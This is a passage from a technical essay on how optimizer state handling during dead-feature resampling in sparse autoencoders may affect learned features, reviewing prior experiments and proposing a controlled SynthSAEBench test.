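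Omitting how the moments are handled matters most when the window is short. The SAE for clinical data treats a feature as dead after 1,000 silent steps. A new gradient of the old size would then move a weight by 0.16α if the moments were kept, but by 3.16α if they were zeroed and the step count stayed global. Two programs that both follow the published description could therefore differ twentyfold in the size of their first steps. With Bricken and colleagues' much longer window, the important omission is how the step count is handled.

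Mendoza-Smith's rule adds to the ambiguity. Every 1,000 steps, it replaces any feature that fired on fewer than five of the last 256,000 inputs, so some replaced features may have received a gradient very recently. The run lasts only 5,000 steps, so a cold start of 2,000 updates would affect new features for much of their training.

Other programs avoid resetting Adam's state by using an auxiliary loss. The Kempner Institute's page for its Overcomplete library describes one that raises the sums of any feature that did not fire in the current batch. This loss treats a rare feature as dead whenever a batch lacks the inputs that activate it. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also uses an auxiliary loss, and at most 3 of 16,384 features were dead at the recorded checkpoints.

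## Whether the choice changes which features are learned

Reinitializing dead features may change the learned dictionary, and the treatment of Adam's state at the reset may change it further. A successful reset does not show whether treating the state differently would have produced a different dictionary. Any such change also has to be compared with the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

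Published evidence suggests that reinitialization matters, but no published experiment appears to vary only the optimizer state at resampling and compare the resulting features. The argument that this state has an effect rests on experiments with other networks, related changes to SAE training, and calculation.

### Reinitialization and the ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues report that resampling produced more features that were likely to be interpretable. Their proxy for interpretability was a feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires. In one of their dictionaries, a group of features with densities around one token in 100,000 was separate from the mostly uninterpretable "ultralow density cluster" at one in ten million. Anecdotally, almost all the features in the denser group had a clear meaning, so they counted the features in that group.

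The proxy works less well in wide dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, where the two groups overlap. Separating the groups there takes two more measurements, the feature's bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors. The paper gives no figure for the increase from resampling. A higher count doesn't show whether the dictionary kept its other features and gained new ones, or ended up with a different set.

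Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues with a simpler reset that gave rare features ordinary random weights. In a comment published with their paper, Nanda reported no dead features, but about 60 percent of the dictionary fell in an ultralow cluster. In Anthropic's 4,096-feature dictionary, 7 percent of features were ultralow and 4 percent were dead.

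Anthropic's data-based seeds may not have caused this gap, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. Nanda's language model had 2,048 neurons in the layer, compared with 512 in Anthropic's, and used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Nanda also counted any feature that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 as ultralow, which would include many features in Anthropic's denser group. A later run with the same settings on a two-layer model produced dead features but few ultralow ones.

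The timing of the resets differed too. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda reinitialized features that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. A feature just below that threshold could fire about 1,200 times between resets, so its moments would not have decayed as they do in a dead feature.

Almost all of Nanda's ultralow features had the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions varied. On one input, 95 percent of them fired. This may be because the sparsity penalty pushes every useless feature toward the direction in which it fires least often. If so, useless features would end up pointing that way whatever weights or optimizer state they started with.

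A second SAE with a different random seed formed a cluster in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda could not interpret this direction, so agreement between seeds is not enough to show that a feature is meaningful.

### Swapping Adam's second moments

The closest controlled evidence on optimizer state comes from much smaller networks. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) swapped the second moments v between two trained networks without changing their weights. Each network compressed two noisy signals, A and B, into a code of two numbers and then reconstructed both. The code was too small to hold both signals in full, so encoding more of one left less room for the other.

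The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network on both signals equally for 100 updates, then make two copies.
2. Train both copies to favor A for 500 updates. One copy always sees A clearly and B through heavy noise. For the other, the clear signal varies from batch to batch, but errors on A count four times as much as errors on B.
3. Check that the two copies are about equally accurate on A, and also on B.
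4. Train both on data that favors B for ten updates, and measure how far their relative accuracy shifts from A toward B.

They repeated this with 40 random seeds and with the roles of the signals reversed. The table shows the average shifts.

| Adam's state at the start of step 4 | Copy that saw A clearly | Copy with weighted errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own state | 0.362 | 0.165 | 0.197 |
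| m exchanged | 0.362 | 0.164 | 0.198 |
| v exchanged | 0.195 | 0.322 | −0.127 |
| Moments and step count reset | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.010 |

Swapping v reversed which network shifted further, though both still shifted toward B. Swapping m made almost no difference. In a smaller side experiment, the two copies differed only in whether the weight on A's errors stayed constant or varied, and swapping v changed the difference from 0.032 to −0.014.

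Most of the effect came from step size. The copy that saw A clearly had a smaller v, which made its average step multiplier nearly twice as large. When Takahashi and colleagues made all the networks take steps of equal length, the difference fell from 0.191 to 0.030. Exchanging v then reduced it to 0.007, so the pattern of v across the weights also had a small effect.

This is relevant to whether to use a global or a local step count after zeroing the moments, since for the same gradients the two differ only in step size. Keeping or borrowing v also changes the relative sizes of the updates across weights.

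The difference between the networks had almost disappeared after 500 updates. This suggests that much of the effect was temporary, although networks with similar accuracy may have learned different codes. When β₂ was 0.9, the exchange no longer reversed the result, as expected if v averages over only about ten updates.

The network is very different from an SAE. It has 308 parameters, no sparsity and no dead units, and its code is smaller than its input instead of larger. Takahashi and colleagues swapped the v values for all the weights in trained networks, while resampling gives new weights to only a few features. They also measured accuracy, not the directions of individual features. The experiment shows that v alone can strongly affect what a network learns over the next ten updates, but not that it affects the final features of an SAE.

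### Related evidence from sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues found that training SAEs with lower learning rates, given enough steps, led to lower loss and more features in the denser group. Step size can therefore affect the number of useful features. A cold start of Adam's state also changes step size, but it raises the effective learning rate only briefly and only for the new features, rather than for the whole run.

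They also tested what goes into Adam's averages. They first gave Adam the full gradient for each decoder column and then rescaled the column to length one. The rescaling canceled any change in length, but m and v still included the part of the gradient that caused it. Removing that part before Adam's update gave a small but real reduction in loss. They do not report whether the features changed.

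*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* compares larger differences in step size. Its method divides out each feature's firing frequency, so rare and common features learn at similar rates. On synthetic data, it recovered the true features better after 1,000 updates than two variants with ordinary gradients did after 100,000. Each variant had its own tuned settings, so the scaling may not explain the whole gap. Still, the effects of scaling features' steps differently can evidently last far longer in a large dictionary than in the 308-parameter network.

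Another experiment suggests that the optimizer can lower the loss without improving the features. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) compares Adam with plain SGD on a small SAE without a decoder, in 24 runs. At the highest learning rate, Adam's loss was almost 50 percent lower than SGD's, but the features were of comparable quality. So a lower loss after a reset would not show that one way of handling the optimizer state had produced better features.

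### How the first steps could change a feature

A resampled feature starts as a copy of one input, which is usually a mixture of many features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic data in which the true features are known. On average, an input contains 34 of them, most with a strength of about 4 to 5, and has a length of 28, so its cosine similarity with any one of them is only about 0.16. The resampled feature therefore starts out slightly similar to a few dozen true features, and training determines which of them it learns, if any.

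Overshoot could affect which features are learned. Suppose the learning rate is 0.001, the input has 512 dimensions and live encoder rows have length one. If the gradients stay steady and at right angles to the seed, ten updates turn a new feature by the following angles.

| Treatment of zeroed moments | Decoder column | Encoder row |
|---|---|---|
| Global step | 51° | 81° |
| Local step | 13° | 49° |
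| Local step and ten-step ramp | 7° | 32° |
| Local step for v only | 5° | 25° |

The encoder row changes direction more because its norm is so small, and after a cold start it mostly reflects the last ten gradients rather than the seed.

Those gradients come mainly from other inputs, because a new feature with zero bias fires on many inputs. There is a 44 percent chance that a kind of input occurring once in 100,000 tokens will be absent from the first ten batches of 8,192 tokens. The feature could therefore turn toward a common source of error, leaving the rare concept without a feature.

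If an old v is much too large, it starves the new feature, which then stays close to its seed for thousands of updates. A check of cosine similarity to the seed would make this look like success, but the feature would still represent a mixture. Meanwhile, the live features keep adjusting to reduce the same error, so little of it may be left for the new feature to explain by the time it can move.

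### Whether the loss corrects the early steps

The main counterargument is that a missing concept keeps causing reconstruction error, which gives a gradient to any feature that fires on the relevant inputs. If overshoot moves a feature away from a concept, that feature could return later or another could take its place. It doesn't matter which feature represents the concept, because the order of features in a dictionary has no meaning. There is also plenty of time for such corrections, since 900,000 steps remained after the last resampling in Anthropic's run, and a cold start is mostly over after about 2,000.

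This argument is reasonable for common concepts but weaker for rare ones. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* analyzes a simplified case in which the feature activations are known and Adam's scaling is fixed. In that case, learning speed scales with the square root of a feature's frequency, so a feature that is 100 times rarer takes about ten times as long to correct. The loss also gives no gradient to a feature killed by overshoot, and the SAE may get stuck in a partial minimum.

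Features may also move less than expected. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tracked the decoder columns of an SAE trained on a language model. After 5 percent of training, most columns were still close to their random starting directions, yet the SAE already explained 80 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 86 percent at the end. If training also puts little pressure on resampled features to move, they could stay near the direction they have after the first few steps. This is only indirect evidence about resampled features, because the measurement covers ordinary features early in training.

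These points suggest that common features would mostly recover from a bad reset. A lasting effect is more likely for rare features, for resets late in training, and for features that die again after the last resampling.

### The difference between random seeds

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that were trained on the same activations but started from different random weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 percent of their features across seeds. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

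Resampling usually replaces a small part of the dictionary. If it replaces 5 percent of the features and the others stay the same, the treatment of Adam's state can change at most 5 percent of the dictionary, while a new seed can change well over half. The seed is therefore the first concern for reproducibility. Testing whether resampling recovers rare concepts requires comparing the resampled features separately.

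How much the training path matters also depends on whether the dictionary is identifiable, meaning that the data allow only one dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. If training always reached that dictionary, the optimizer's state could change only how quickly it got there. If several dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well, small differences during training could determine which one is learned.

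Korznikov and colleagues tested this kind of recovery on synthetic data with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions. When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. A BatchTopK SAE chooses its active features across a whole batch instead of separately for each input. It recovered only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67 percent of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct its inputs reasonably well even when it has learned almost none of the true features.

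With more realistic, unequal feature frequencies, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent of the features and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The reconstruction loss seems to determine common features much better than rare ones, which again suggests that any effect of optimizer state would be mostly on the rare ones.

### What standard scores can miss

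Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs whose decoder columns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions, so each column could turn by at most 37 degrees. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction has practically no chance of starting that close to a particular meaningful one. The table compares such an SAE with an ordinary one on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

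| Score | Fully trained | Columns kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Classifying concepts with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a feature fires from a short description of it. It barely changed, and the editing score did not fall. These scores could easily fail to detect a reset that turned some features by 25 degrees, and two very different dictionaries could also score equally well.

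SynthSAEBench avoids this problem because its true features are known. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Some are correlated, and they form a hierarchy in which some can be active only when a broader one is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 features, because an SAE for a language model probably also has too few features to represent everything. Their main measure of recovery is the average cosine similarity between learned and true features, with each learned feature matched to a different true one so that the average is as high as possible.

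This average varies little between seeds. Three BatchTopK runs in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* scored 0.724, 0.725 and 0.727. But an effect limited to resampled features could barely change the average. If 50 of the 4,096 features were resampled and their average similarity rose by 0.1, the overall score would rise by only 0.0012, less than the spread between these runs. Two runs could also score the same while recovering different true features.

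### The missing experiment

A direct test would start several copies of one half-trained SAE from the same checkpoint and vary only Adam's state:

1. Train an SAE on SynthSAEBench for 50,000 steps, about a quarter of the standard run, and save it with its optimizer state.
2. Choose the dead features and draw one new vector for each.
3. Make a copy of the checkpoint for each branch in the table below, overwriting the same features in each.
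4. Finish training every branch on the same batches in the same order.
5. Repeat the procedure from six random seeds.

| Branch | New vectors | Adam's state for the new features |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | same | old moments, global step |
| Zero, global step | same | zero moments, global step |
| Zero, local step | same | zero moments, local step |
| Borrow | same | zero m, median v of live features, global step |
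| Nudged repeat | same, but changed by about one part in a million | zero moments, local step |
| New inputs | drawn again | zero moments, local step |
| Frozen | same, with decoder columns held fixed | zero moments, local step |

The nudged repeat is essential because neural network training can amplify tiny differences, so two branches may end up with different features even if the change between them was trivial. The branch with new inputs shows how much the choice of seed vectors matters. The frozen branch shows what each score would be if the new decoder columns learned nothing.

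The SAE also needs enough dead features, and a few hundred would suffice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found none in ReLU SAEs when they raised the sparsity penalty gradually. BatchTopK with an auxiliary loss left only 39 to 49 dead features in the three runs with the scores above. A ReLU SAE with the full penalty from the start, or BatchTopK without the auxiliary loss, would probably leave more.

The optimizer moments of long-dead features have decayed, so testing the effect of recent optimizer state would require another set of runs in which the program overwrites a few hundred randomly chosen live features.

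Two of the benchmark's settings could hide an effect. Its rarest features fire on one input in 2,000, so they appear in about 40 percent of batches of 1,024. Features in language models can be thousands of times rarer. The software lets users lower the firing rates, and at least one version of the experiment should use lower rates.

The default learning rate of 0.0003 also makes a cold start milder. By the same calculation as before, ten updates at this rate would turn a decoder column by 25 degrees and a short encoder row by 66. Repeating the runs at 0.001 would show whether the effect grows with the learning rate.

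A full run takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100. Six starting runs and 42 branches would take about 8 to 11 hours, not counting the variations in firing rate, learning rate or age of the optimizer state.

### What would count as an effect

To compare branches a and b, the program would pair each decoder column in a with a different column in b, choosing the pairs with the highest total cosine similarity. It would then calculate

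```
D(a, b) = 1 − average similarity of the pairs that contain
              a feature resampled in a
```

and average D(a, b) with D(b, a). Matching against the whole dictionary matters because a live feature in one branch may have learned what a resampled feature learned in the other.

The main comparison, chosen in advance, should be between the global and local step after zeroing. If D between these branches is no larger than D between the local-step branch and its nudged repeat, the state had no detectable effect on the features. If it is larger for all six seeds, chance is an unlikely explanation, since that would happen less than 2 percent of the time if larger and smaller were equally likely for each seed.

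The size of the effect can then be compared with that of drawing new seed vectors:

```
relative effect = (D_state − D_nudge) / (D_inputs − D_nudge)
```

A ratio near zero means the optimizer state hardly matters, and a ratio near one means it matters about as much as the choice of inputs. The ratio is useful only if its denominator is clearly above zero. Comparing branches that started from different random seeds gives the larger baseline that Paulo and Belrose measured.

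Determining which set of features is better, not just whether the sets differ, requires comparing each with the true features, for example by averaging the similarity of each resampled feature to its match. If that similarity varies by about 0.2 from feature to feature, 400 resampled features and six seeds should be enough to detect an average difference of about 0.015. Features that die again should be included with a similarity of zero. Otherwise, a treatment that killed most of the new features could look good because of the few that survived.

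The program should take these measurements after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 updates as well as at the end. An early difference that later disappears would mean the state affected the speed or path of learning but not the final dictionary.

A lasting effect on SynthSAEBench would still need to be confirmed in a language model, where features may not be single directions and no one knows the true ones. Comparing D with the nudged repeat would still work there, but it would take much more compute, since Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 GPU for each SAE. A test limited to the global step, the local step and the nudged repeat would take about 180 GPU-hours for six seeds.
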